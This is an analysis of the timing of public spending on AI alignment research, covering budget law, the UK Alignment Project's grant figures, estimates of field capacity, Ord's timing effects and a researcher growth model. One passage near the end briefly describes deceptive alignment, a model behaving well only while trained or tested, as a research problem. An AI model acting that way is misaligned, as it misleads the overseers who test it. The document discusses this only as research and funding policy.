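# When to spend public money on AI alignment research: building capacity now or holding funds for later

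## What the timing decision is and who takes it

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including the science of testing whether they do. Companies, universities and non-profit groups do most of it. Governments have recently begun to provide a little funding, and they have to decide when to spend as well as how much. Timing matters because the same money buys something different in a small field with poorly defined problems than it would three years later in a larger field with better tools.

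The argument for waiting starts with the fact that alignment problems change. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, warned in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work for today's models may fail on more capable ones. If that is right, some of the money spent this year will go on problems that nobody has in 2030. The argument against waiting is that the answers may come too late. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, said in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* that alignment was not progressing fast enough relative to AI itself. His employer awards the grants, so his view is not disinterested, but the argument does not depend on his view of the pace. There may be an arrival date, a year in which AI becomes capable enough that alignment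 work finished later no longer helps with the main risk. Research that misses that date is worth very little, even if it is cheap.

OpenAI, which gives money to the British programme, sees the same uncertainty as a reason to spend early. Business Today, in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, quoted the company's view that breakthroughs may "change the shape of the alignment problem", so somebody should support research that would matter even if the dominant methods fail to scale. That seems a fair argument for some kinds of spending. The chance that the problem will change is a good reason to delay narrow work on current models, but a much weaker reason to delay work that does not depend on them, or to delay training people who can change direction later.

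### Four things to do with the same sum

Suppose a ministry has 12 million pounds for alignment. It can pay for research now, as the British programme does by funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict. The funder gets a finding that stays useful only if future models are trained in roughly the same way as present ones.

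The ministry can instead pay for capacity, meaning the researchers, supervisors, institutions, grant staff and computing access needed to turn money into research. One example is the US National AI Research Resource, a pilot that has given academics shared computing, data and tools since 2024. Roll Call, in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), reported a 29–0 committee vote in June in favour of putting it into law. In practice, research and capacity overlap. The British programme also pays the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Even if their papers turn out to be useless for alignment, the field will have gained senior economists who understand the problem.

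A third option is to commit now and pay later. Governments often do this with large equipment. In the research budgets published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), the Met Office's allocation rises from £327 million in 2026/27 to £456 million in 2027/28, then falls back to £337 million, because a supercomputer contract requires a milestone payment in the middle year. A ministry could sign a similar agreement with an alignment institute whose second phase starts in 2029. The institute could hire on the basis of that promise, but the ministry would lose most of its freedom to change its mind.

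The ministry can instead hold a reserve, setting money aside by law or policy for a later year without yet choosing the recipients. This is easy to confuse with not budgeting the money. A ministry that spends £5 million this year and expects to find £20 million in 2029 has set nothing aside, and in 2029 it will have to compete for it against every other claim on the budget.

### Appropriation, obligation and outlay

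American budget law has a separate term for each step between a legislature's vote and the payment to a researcher, and these terms are useful in any country.

An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend a sum for a stated purpose within a stated period. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $590 million for the Commerce Department's international trade work. Of that, $102 million would stay available until September 30, 2028, and the department would have to commit the other $488 million by September 30, 2027. Such a commitment, for example a signed grant, is called an obligation, and it uses up the appropriation before any money is paid. The payment itself is called an outlay and may come much later. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a security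 research scheme, the Challenge Fund, that normally pays recipients monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones.

Suppose an agency has a one-year appropriation of $12 million. In June it signs four-year grants worth $9 million, which is the obligation. By the end of September it has paid out $1 million, which is the outlay. It still owes its grantees $8 million, which it can pay in later years. The agency has not committed the other $3 million, and its permission to do so lapses when the fiscal year ends. Congress can also cancel an appropriation before an agency has spent it, which is a rescission. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, Congress put $1 billion into the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, in 2021 and rescinded $100 million of earlier appropriations in fiscal 2024.

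In these terms the four uses of a $12 million appropriation might look like this (the payment profiles are invented for illustration):

| Use | Obligated in year 1 | Paid in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Research now | $12m | $6m, $6m, 0, 0 |
| Capacity now | $12m | $3m, $3m, $3m, $3m |
| Commit now, pay later | $12m | 0, 0, $6m, $6m |
| Reserve | 0 | 0 until someone decides |

A late-paying commitment and a reserve have the same cash flows for two years, but they create different obligations. The $12 million in the reserve is not promised to any recipient, so a finance ministry or legislature that needs savings can take it. The commitment is safer for the recipient, but only if it binds the government, which an announcement does not do.

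### Who decides, and how much they spend now

In Britain the Treasury's Spending Review sets totals for several years, DSIT divides its share among agencies, and the AI Security Institute chooses projects. Much of the timing is therefore decided well above the people who read the grant applications. DSIT plans £66 million for the Institute in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year to 2029/30, which is meant to maintain current operations. Over the same years the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, rises from £184 million to £400 million. The government has in effect already made a timing choice about the Institute by holding its budget flat in cash from 2026/27, which means it will fall slowly after inflation. DSIT treats the figures as a guide and can move some money between years.

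Only part of that £60 million a year goes to alignment. It also pays for model testing and a technical staff of more than 100. Some of the Institute's grants extend beyond alignment too. The Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, also covers subjects such as cyber-attacks and misuse.

The Institute leads the dedicated programme, the Alignment Project, which started on July 30, 2025 with over £15 million. By February 20, 2026 its funding had passed £27 million and the first grants had gone to 60 projects in 8 countries, as DSIT announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and invited 101 full proposals. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average works out at roughly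 £450,000.

Only part of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. The remaining sum, a little over £21 million, came from contributors that include Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences as well as public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, so the public share must be smaller than that.

In February both DSIT and the AI Security Institute said that a second round would open in the summer, but it does not seem to have opened. The Institute lists applications as closed on its page *The Alignment Project* and calls a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", although it expects to run other academic grants. Any research group that planned its hiring around a summer call was relying on a press release that created no obligation to open one.

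In the United States, more bodies share the decision. The White House requests money, one set of congressional committees authorises programmes, another appropriates the funds, and an agency signs the commitments. The relevant office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It mainly evaluates models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats, which overlaps with alignment research but is not the same. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and up to $10 million to the centre, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put the centre's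 $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also reported in November 2026 that the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

What the centre will get next is an open question, and the range is startling for so small an office:

- The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise it to $27 million, as the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) sets out. About $11 million of the increase is for evaluating American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research on evaluations and their publication.
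- The bill that the same committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.
- Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient, offered an amendment for $100 million a year, and withdrew it. Roll Call quoted Obernolte's admission that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".
- By late November an AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote contained $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on Republican plans to pass it before the new Congress meets on January 3.

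An authorisation only provides a basis for a later appropriation, so an office cannot sign a grant based on an authorisation alone. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but the Senate committee's draft spending bill was dated November 12.

Other governments contribute less or do so through general programmes. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is giving the Alignment Project up to $1 million (presumably Canadian dollars) through CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, for work in Canada. Australia's AI Safety Institute joined the coalition in February 2026, but the British announcements list no sum for it. No European Union body is among the listed funders. The EU funds AI research largely through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, so counting that budget as alignment money would greatly overstate its spending on alignment.

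General AI funding in Britain is also easy to mistake for alignment funding. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government release reposted by UKPOL. The Alignment Project's entire budget, including private money, is less than 2 per cent of that. The US has pledged 500 times the American centre's yearly allocation for using AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of the people trained with these larger budgets may later move into alignment, but until they do, the money should not be counted as alignment funding.

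### Ord's five timing effects

Discussions of whether to work early or late usually start from *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord considered researchers' time rather than public money, and asked when an hour of it does the most good against risks to humanity's survival. One effect, which he calls nearsightedness, favours delay. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so early work may go to the wrong risk, the wrong approach, or something that others would have done anyway.

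The remaining four favour an early start. Course setting means finding and correcting a wrong direction, and an earlier correction improves more of the later work. Self-improvement covers training, better organisation and other lasting gains in ability, which bring benefits for more years if they come first. Growth means using labour now to obtain more later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred later hours, though growing too fast could dilute a movement or make it collapse. Serial depth is the need to finish some stages before others can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure of this one, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

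Ord concluded that the next decade should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that research on specific risks should mostly come later. Specific research done immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or direction might have ten times as much value. Ord presented these figures as plausible, without a model or data to support them. He also allowed that some early research is necessary to learn whether a risk is real, to earn academic respect, or to keep a movement together.

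The most important assumption in Ord's essay was that decades of work lay ahead. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. On Ord's schedule, the decade of preparation ended in 2024, before the Alignment Project existed, so a government that starts now has to build capacity and fund research at the same time. An earlier arrival date would leave even less time to do one before the other. It would also weaken the case for both delay and slow investments such as doctoral training.

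It is unclear whether the advice was good even for its own decade. The essay first appeared with the Global Priorities Project, and twelve years later a forum revived it and asked readers that question. One replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power it needed, and that growth efforts had lost people and money several times. Another thought that people who expect advanced AI to arrive early had too much influence on the discussion. A few comments prove little, but they do show that people who know the argument well still disagree about how it turned out.

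There is a further gap between Ord's problem and a government's. Ord's resources stay with whoever saves them. A ministry's may not, so the list of effects can tell it what would be best to do later without telling it whether the money will still be there. A budget holder therefore has more to answer than Ord did, and the order matters, because a bad answer early on can make the later questions pointless:

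1. How much can the field use well this year, and how quickly can that amount grow?
2. What would waiting buy, in better models, clearer problems or cheaper research labour?
3. Can this government legally keep money for a later year, and what happens to it in the meantime?
4. Will political support last until then?
5. Given those answers and a range of arrival dates, what should the spending schedule be?
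6. How fast should the grant programme expand, and how many years should each grant cover?
7. Which part of the early and the late spending should fall to foundations, which face different rules?
8. What has to be true before the later money goes out, and who checks?

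## Estimating how much the field can use now and how fast it can grow

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before the value of the last grant falls below the funder's standard. The figure therefore depends on that standard. A funder who wants only work that could change the field's direction might run out of proposals at £10 million, while one who accepts competent papers could spend £100 million. Before estimating capacity, a budget holder should describe the weakest grant that would still be worth making.

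### Reading the Alignment Project's first round

The Alignment Project gives the best public evidence on how many proposals a government can find. It made 60 awards from more than 800 applications, a success rate of at most 7.5 per cent. That rate does not by itself show that the field could have used thirteen times as much money.

The rate does not support that conclusion. The 800 were expressions of interest, not full proposals. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the first stage closed on 10 September 2025 and applicants would hear the outcome on 17 September. A week is enough time to remove irrelevant applications, but hardly enough to judge whether 700 ideas deserved money. A success rate also depends on how easy it is to apply. If a shorter form had brought in 1,600 applications, the rate would have fallen below 4 per cent even if the number of good projects had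 stayed the same.

The 101 full applications are much more informative. Staff at the AI Security Institute had already helped those teams improve their plans, budgets and account of how the research would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 59 per cent succeeded, which left 41 refusals. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding those 41 would have cost roughly £18 million more. The round could therefore have used between £27 million, if none of the refused proposals were good enough, and about £45 million, if all of them were. The Institute could narrow that range by publishing, without names, the reviewers' scores for the ten weakest awards and the ten strongest refusals.

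The evidence about the lower end is better. When the programme's funding grew from £15 million to £27 million, it found projects for the extra money without a new call for proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company's contribution as increasing the number of already-vetted projects that the round could fund. OpenAI was explaining its own donation, but its account is consistent with the grant figures, since £15 million would have paid for only about 33 of the 60 projects at the average grant size. So the field almost certainly had spare capacity at £15 million, but we don't know whether it had any left at £27 million.

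The £27 million is also not a yearly figure, because the first round of a new programme collects ideas that have built up for years, and a second round might attract fewer. Some of the refused teams may also have found money elsewhere. A funder can check this cheaply by asking all 41 teams a year later whether they did the work anyway, did it with another funder's money, or dropped it, and counting only the dropped projects as capacity that went unused for lack of money.

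The type of grant matters at least as much as the number of applicants. The Alignment Project caps each grant at £1 million, while *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recommended more than $70 million over two years for a single technical laboratory, Redwood Research. That is nearly twice the Alignment Project's total funding, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit laboratory, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

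These announcements come from the funders and recipients, and they show only that someone was willing to commit the money. Still, a ministry that runs out of good proposals for small project grants has found the limit of only that type of grant, and the field may be able to use more money in other forms.

### Quality at the margin

Average quality can stay high while the last few grants are poor, so a funder needs to know about the people and projects nearest the cut-off. Some of the most detailed data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers for about three months. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 cohort:

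| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |
| Went on the waiting list | 63 |

The success rate was 5.7 per cent, even lower than the Alignment Project's. But mentors had ranked only 63 of the unsuccessful applicants. More places and supervision might therefore have allowed the cohort to grow by half, far less than the roughly seventeenfold growth needed to accept every applicant.

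Those 63 would probably not have been much worse than the people who got in. MATS (2026) compared application data with the ratings that mentors later gave participants, and the data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. With so much luck in the selection, the people just above and just below the cutoff must be hard to tell apart. The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts.

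That stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because mentors rate people they chose themselves and may adjust their expectations to whoever turns up. Some experienced people in the field think the median fellow now has a worse understanding of why advanced AI might be dangerous, which is the quality they care about most. MATS staff answer that technical ability has risen and that most mentors now want people who can run experiments. Both could be right, and their disagreement is a good reason to write down the standard before looking at the scores.

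A government funder can run a cleaner test of whether the field could use more money. It can fund a few randomly chosen proposals from just below the funding cutoff, then two years later ask reviewers to assess their results alongside those of proposals above the cutoff, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers cannot tell the two groups apart, the cutoff was too high or the budget too small.

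### Posts, supervisors, grant staff and computing

Money produces research only if every other input is available, so a funder should look for the scarcest one. Early-career researchers are not scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships this year, and many of those fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Yet many also leave places unfilled, because their organisers either cannot find enough good applicants or cannot recognise them.

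Senior people are much harder to find. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of researchers able to supervise others. An organisation with too few supervisors cannot train anyone, so it hires only people who can already work alone. This can leave a post unfilled for months while hundreds of capable juniors look for work. Managers and senior operations staff are also hard to find. One such vacancy can delay filling several research posts, because nobody is there to run payroll or recruitment.

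MATS runs a training programme, so it may have an interest in the conclusion, which rests on only 23 interviews. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme. Plenty of people are therefore willing to supervise, and the shortage seems to be of supervisors whom a selective programme would trust, or of places for them. A ministry should ask its grantees how many trainees each supervisor has now, and how many each could take while still giving everyone at least, say, an hour a week. The difference is the extra training capacity that the ministry could fund immediately.

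Funders can easily overlook their own grant staff as a limit on spending. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, the writer expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account. The writer had reason to make the job sound important, but Coefficient Giving's technical safety team did make more than $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

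A shortage of grantmakers keeps out people who would be working on AI safety if someone had found and funded them. Sceptics doubt there is a shortage because, if about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 of them make grants, there is one grantmaker for every 28 people. But that ratio counts only people already in the field, so it can't show how many others are missing for lack of a grantmaker.

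A shortage of research staff, rather than administrators, often limits how much a government can fund. In its Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute gives each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who helps to finish the application over about two weeks. If a similar job took three working days for each of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted teams, it would take 303 days, or nearly one and a half people working for a year. Giving each of the 60 winners one day of advice a month would take another 720 days a year. A second round of the same size would therefore use more time from the kind of researchers the field is short of, and that time would not appear in the grants budget.

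Computing is the easiest input to buy. MATS (2026) gives each fellow $8,000 a month for computing, compared with a stipend of $5,000. The AI Security Institute offers its grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. To measure any shortage, funders could collect the ratio of computing requested to computing granted and the number of projects that changed their design because they could not get enough. If researchers are waiting for computing, extra money can help within weeks, whereas training a supervisor takes years.

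### How large the field is

Estimates of the field's size disagree because they count different things. A list of 70 technical AI safety organisations from September 2025 adds up to 645 full-time equivalents, 620 of them at organisations still operating. Its compiler found the organisations through web searches and estimated each one's staff from its website. A similar count in 2022 found about 300. The field grew by about 26 per cent a year between the two counts, and a curve fitted to the data from 2010 onwards gives 21 per cent. About 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

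The list counts people at organisations known for AI safety, so it only approximates the number of people working on it. It leaves out academics who do relevant work under another name and has little coverage of Chinese groups. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a member of the centre estimates that it has about 18 technical staff. It also lists Apart Research twice, which inflates the total. The true number is probably higher than 620, perhaps much higher, but the growth rate may be roughly right if the omissions have stayed similar over time.

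The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 48 AI safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, a fifteenfold rise over the years when the headcount doubled. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, using a broad definition of safety that includes protecting models against malicious inputs. Part of the rise reflects the growth of the conferences, which accepted about two and a half times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. But safety's share of all accepted papers also rose, from 1 per cent to 6 per cent.

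Most of these new authors work outside the known safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available in 2026. This is fairly good news for a ministry, because many people already publish on neighbouring problems and could use an alignment grant without a training programme. However, some of them would describe their existing work as alignment in a grant application and continue it unchanged.

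The figures for training are harder to interpret. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and a summary covering several programmes gives a similar figure. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* advises caution about both, because short or remote programmes probably do worse. That caution seems justified, because if 80 per cent of this year's 2,000 fellows stayed, they would add 1,600 people to a technical field that had only about 620 on the list a year earlier. Some fellows attend two programmes, some return to a degree, and the list misses people. Even so, the share of all fellows who take full-time jobs in the field cannot be close to 80 per cent unless the field is several times larger than the list suggests.

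The underlying survey covers only the 123 MATS alumni who chose to reply in the third quarter of 2025, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound. Depending on the cohort, 83 to 100 per cent of respondents were at an AI safety organisation, and 50 to 100 per cent were at a frontier laboratory, meaning one of the companies that build the most advanced models. These categories must overlap, so readers cannot tell from the table how many people at those companies work on safety.

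### A model of growth

The strongest reason to spend early is that researchers can train more researchers. A simple model makes the claim precise:

researchers next year = (researchers now × share who stay) + (supervisors × trainees per supervisor × share of trainees who remain in the field)

The model starts with 600 researchers, 90 per cent of whom stay each year. One in five can supervise, which gives 120 supervisors. Each trains two people a year, and 80 per cent of the trainees remain. In the first year the field keeps 540 people and gains 192, so it grows by 22 per cent. The model uses two trainees per supervisor because this brings growth close to the observed rate. The one-in-five share and the 90 per cent retention rate are guesses.

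If public money pays for a third trainee per supervisor, the field gains 288 people in the first year instead of 192. MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort and is moving to three cohorts a year, so a mentor who took part in almost every cohort would have roughly three trainees a year. If the funding is delayed by two years, the field stays at two trainees per supervisor during the delay and then moves to three.

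How fast the field can grow depends on where the supervisors come from. In the optimistic version, one in five researchers can always supervise, including some who were trainees a year earlier. In the cautious version, nobody trained during the five years becomes a supervisor within that period, and the number of supervisors grows by 10 per cent a year as people already in the field gain experience.

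| Year | Optimistic, fund now | Optimistic, wait two years | Cautious, fund now | Cautious, wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 828 | 732 | 828 | 732 |
| 2 | 1,143 | 893 | 1,062 | 870 |
| 3 | 1,577 | 1,232 | 1,304 | 1,131 |
| 4 | 2,176 | 1,701 | 1,557 | 1,402 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 2,347 | 1,823 | 1,683 |

In the optimistic version, starting early gives the field 656 more researchers in year five, and the gap is still widening. In the cautious version, it gives the field 140 more. These are the extra people trained in the first two years who have not since left, with no compounding growth. The gap peaks at 192 at the end of year two and then shrinks.

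The cautious version seems closer to the truth, at least for the first few years. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently, let alone supervise anyone. So spending on training now mainly gets researchers into the field sooner, which is worth a lot if advanced AI arrives in three years and less if it arrives in fifteen. A ministry that wants the field's growth to compound has to pay for supervisors.

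A public funder can do this faster than the model allows by buying senior academics out of teaching, or by recruiting established people from neighbouring subjects, as the Alignment Project did with economists. It can also pay for research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so more people could relieve the bottleneck. A senior recruit still needs time to learn which alignment problems are worth working on, though probably less than a new graduate.

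At MATS's rates, ten weeks of stipend and computing cost about $30,000 per fellow, excluding housing, meals and staff. The model's 120 additional trainees in year one would therefore cost about $3.6 million. If 96 of them stay in the field, employing them at $150,000 each would cost $14.4 million every year. A ministry that funds a cohort without asking who will pay these salaries may only produce applicants who can't find jobs.

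### Growth that would have happened anyway

Part of this growth is already under way. The 22 per cent growth in the model happens without any public money, and Coefficient Giving alone spends far more on technical safety than the Alignment Project does. If foundations would have paid for the third trainee within a year or so, public funding has only replaced foundation money. If half of the additional trainees would have entered the field anyway, the cautious version's advantage falls from 140 to 70.

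This objection applies especially to highly selective programmes, because people who get into a programme with a 3 per cent acceptance rate are the most likely to enter the field by another route. Public money has a clearer effect where private funders are absent, for example at a university with no alignment group, or among people who need a long fellowship because they are changing subject. Tracking the runners-up also helps to estimate a programme's effect. If 60 per cent of them are working on alignment two years later and 80 per cent of the fellows are, the effect is at most about 20 percentage points, and may be smaller because the fellows probably started out somewhat stronger.

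### Leavers and skills that date

Some graduates go on to make AI more capable, which may bring forward the date the funding was meant to prepare for. A 2024 MATS alumni analysis identified only three such people, including one on Anthropic's pretraining team (pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text) and one whose job there combined alignment with pretraining. But three is a minimum, because people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

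How much this matters depends on how much alignment work each person who joins a capabilities team cancels out. Suppose that 80 per cent of trainees stay in alignment, 10 per cent join capabilities teams and each of the latter cancels out one alignment researcher. The useful share is then 70 per cent, and the advantage in year five falls from 140 to about 120, which is tolerable. If each cancelled out eight, the programme would achieve nothing. Few people would defend a ratio that high for an ordinary junior engineer, since the companies have many other applicants, but it is less implausible for an exceptional one. A funder can reduce the risk by tying support to a specific research post after the fellowship, although forbidding people to change jobs would be impractical and unfair.

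Skills also lose value. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of that work. In the model, this has the same effect as people leaving. If 30 per cent of researchers leave or become unproductive each year, instead of 10 per cent, the early start is worth only about 60 people in year five.

The usual reply is to train people's judgement instead, so that they can choose a good problem, notice a bad experiment and check what an AI system has produced. The same interviewees expect these abilities to become more valuable. They are also the hardest to teach in ten weeks, and teaching them takes more of a supervisor's time, which makes the shortage of supervisors worse. The reply is sound, but it favours fewer trainees and longer training than the headcount model implies.

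### When the money goes into pay

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that a larger budget means more research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, points out that if people are the only input, spending by definition equals the number of scientists multiplied by their average wage. More government spending can therefore raise the wage without increasing the number of scientists.

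Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with American wage data. Most research spending is salaries, and the supply of research workers responds slowly to pay, so a significant part of any increase goes into higher wages. During the defence build-up from 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent relative to GDP. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Evaluations that ignore the wage effect may overstate the benefits of research policy by 30 to 50 per cent. Private firms also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

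A funder can easily miss this loss. Suppose the field has 600 researchers who cost £150,000 each, or £90 million, and a government adds £9 million. At the old wage, this would pay for 60 more researchers. If competition raises pay by 5 per cent across the field and other budgets stay fixed, the combined £99 million pays for about 629. The government can point to 57 researchers on its grants, but the field has gained only 29, because the other 28 came from organisations that could no longer afford them.

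Romer considered three replies, and they fare differently for alignment than for American science in the 1990s:

- Research also needs equipment, which money can buy more easily than people. Romer thought this a weak defence of general subsidies, because equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending. In alignment, computing can cost more than a trainee's stipend, so the reply is much stronger. It still favours paying for computing directly.
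- Public money may move scientists to better projects even if it creates no new ones. Romer doubted that governments choose better than markets do. But a ministry that funds alignment wants exactly this kind of movement, out of general machine learning and into a neglected problem, and higher pay is one way to get it. The reply fails when the new grantee comes from another alignment group.
- Supply may respond in the long run. It did respond in one respect that Romer documented: between 1986 and 1995, the number of American science and engineering doctorates going to foreign citizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number going to Americans rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

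The Alignment Project had applicants from 42 countries, by the AI Security Institute's count, and its awards were not confined to Britain. A national programme that recruits across borders draws on a much larger supply of researchers than one that can pay only domestic institutions, so it should push up wages less.

Romer concluded that governments should spend more on training scientists and less on raising the demand for them. This fits the case for building capacity now, but American universities could take in more doctoral students because they already had professors to teach them. Alignment research needs more supervisors before it can train more researchers.

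Goolsbee's numbers come from defence physicists forty years ago, so they don't carry over directly to alignment. Alignment is a field of several hundred people beside an industry of many thousands, and it can probably recruit more easily than physics could in 1982. But the supply of senior researchers who already know the subject is close to fixed for a year or two, so a ministry should watch their pay. It can do this by recording the salary requested in grant applications for the same grade of post each year.

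### Signs that money has outrun capacity

The evidence supports a larger public budget than £15 million for a round like the Alignment Project's, provided that much of the increase goes to supervisors, managers and computing. It says little about how far above £27 million a government could go. A funder will have to find out by raising the budget and watching for trouble, which tends to show up in the following places:

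- Reviewers' scores for the weakest tenth of awards fall from one round to the next, even though the average holds up.
- The same senior researchers appear on more and more grants. A person named as supervisor on six projects is not supervising six projects.
- Grantees ask for extensions because they could not hire, or return money at the end of the year. An underspend of 5 per cent is normal in research, but 25 per cent probably means that the posts were imaginary.
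- Salaries requested for comparable posts rise faster than they do in the rest of machine learning, while the number of people in the field barely moves.
- New grantees turn out to have left other alignment organisations, which then advertise the same posts.
- Fellows finish their training and cannot find work, at the same time as employers complain that they cannot find staff. That combination points to missing supervisors.
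- Decisions slow down. The Challenge Fund aims to decide within four weeks of a full application, so a funder with a similar target can see quickly when its staff have too much to read.
- Successful proposals look increasingly like the applicants' previous work with a new introduction.

Of these signs, decision times and salary requests change within months, but poor research may take two or three years to become obvious, and by then the funder could have committed to several more rounds of grants. The early signs should therefore be enough to pause a funding increase. They are a poor reason to cut existing grants, because dismissing trained people destroys the capacity the funder has just paid for.

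## Estimating what waiting would buy

A ministry that has more money than the field can use well this year can pay to enlarge the field or save some of the money for later. Saving makes sense only if the money will buy more later. It could, because by then researchers may understand the problems better, have more capable models to study, or be able to hand part of the work to AI systems that cost far less than people.

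A budget holder should estimate these gains separately, since they help different kinds of work. Cheap AI labour helps a great deal with running experiments but very little with working out which experiments would matter. In the spending schedule, the budget holder then compares the estimates with the break-even multiplier, which is how many times more productive later money must be to justify holding it.

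### Better-defined problems

A problem is well defined when researchers agree on what would count as solving it, and much of alignment has not reached that point. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a planning note for a research team, David Africa (2026) reported that the team had not yet found the precise questions it needed for three of its five agendas. One example is deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well only while people are training or testing it. To study it properly, researchers have to define it precisely enough that a test for it would measure the right thing.

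Research on a badly posed question can lose its value quickly. In 2026 Anthropic set nine copies of its Claude model to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people supervise systems cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days. But the experiment used very small models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. The spending therefore produced a good demonstration of automated research, but no method for the models people actually use.

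Tests go out of date too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that researchers need to select benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) afresh for each model, because the old tasks are easy for more capable models.

Other work has lasted. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. Nobody could test this properly at the time. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists debate among the theoretical ideas of that period, some of which researchers could test once models improved. People are still working on debate eight years later, though it is unclear whether it works. Africa reports slow progress at Google DeepMind even with a strong team, partly because the AI juries'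 judgements were too closely correlated.

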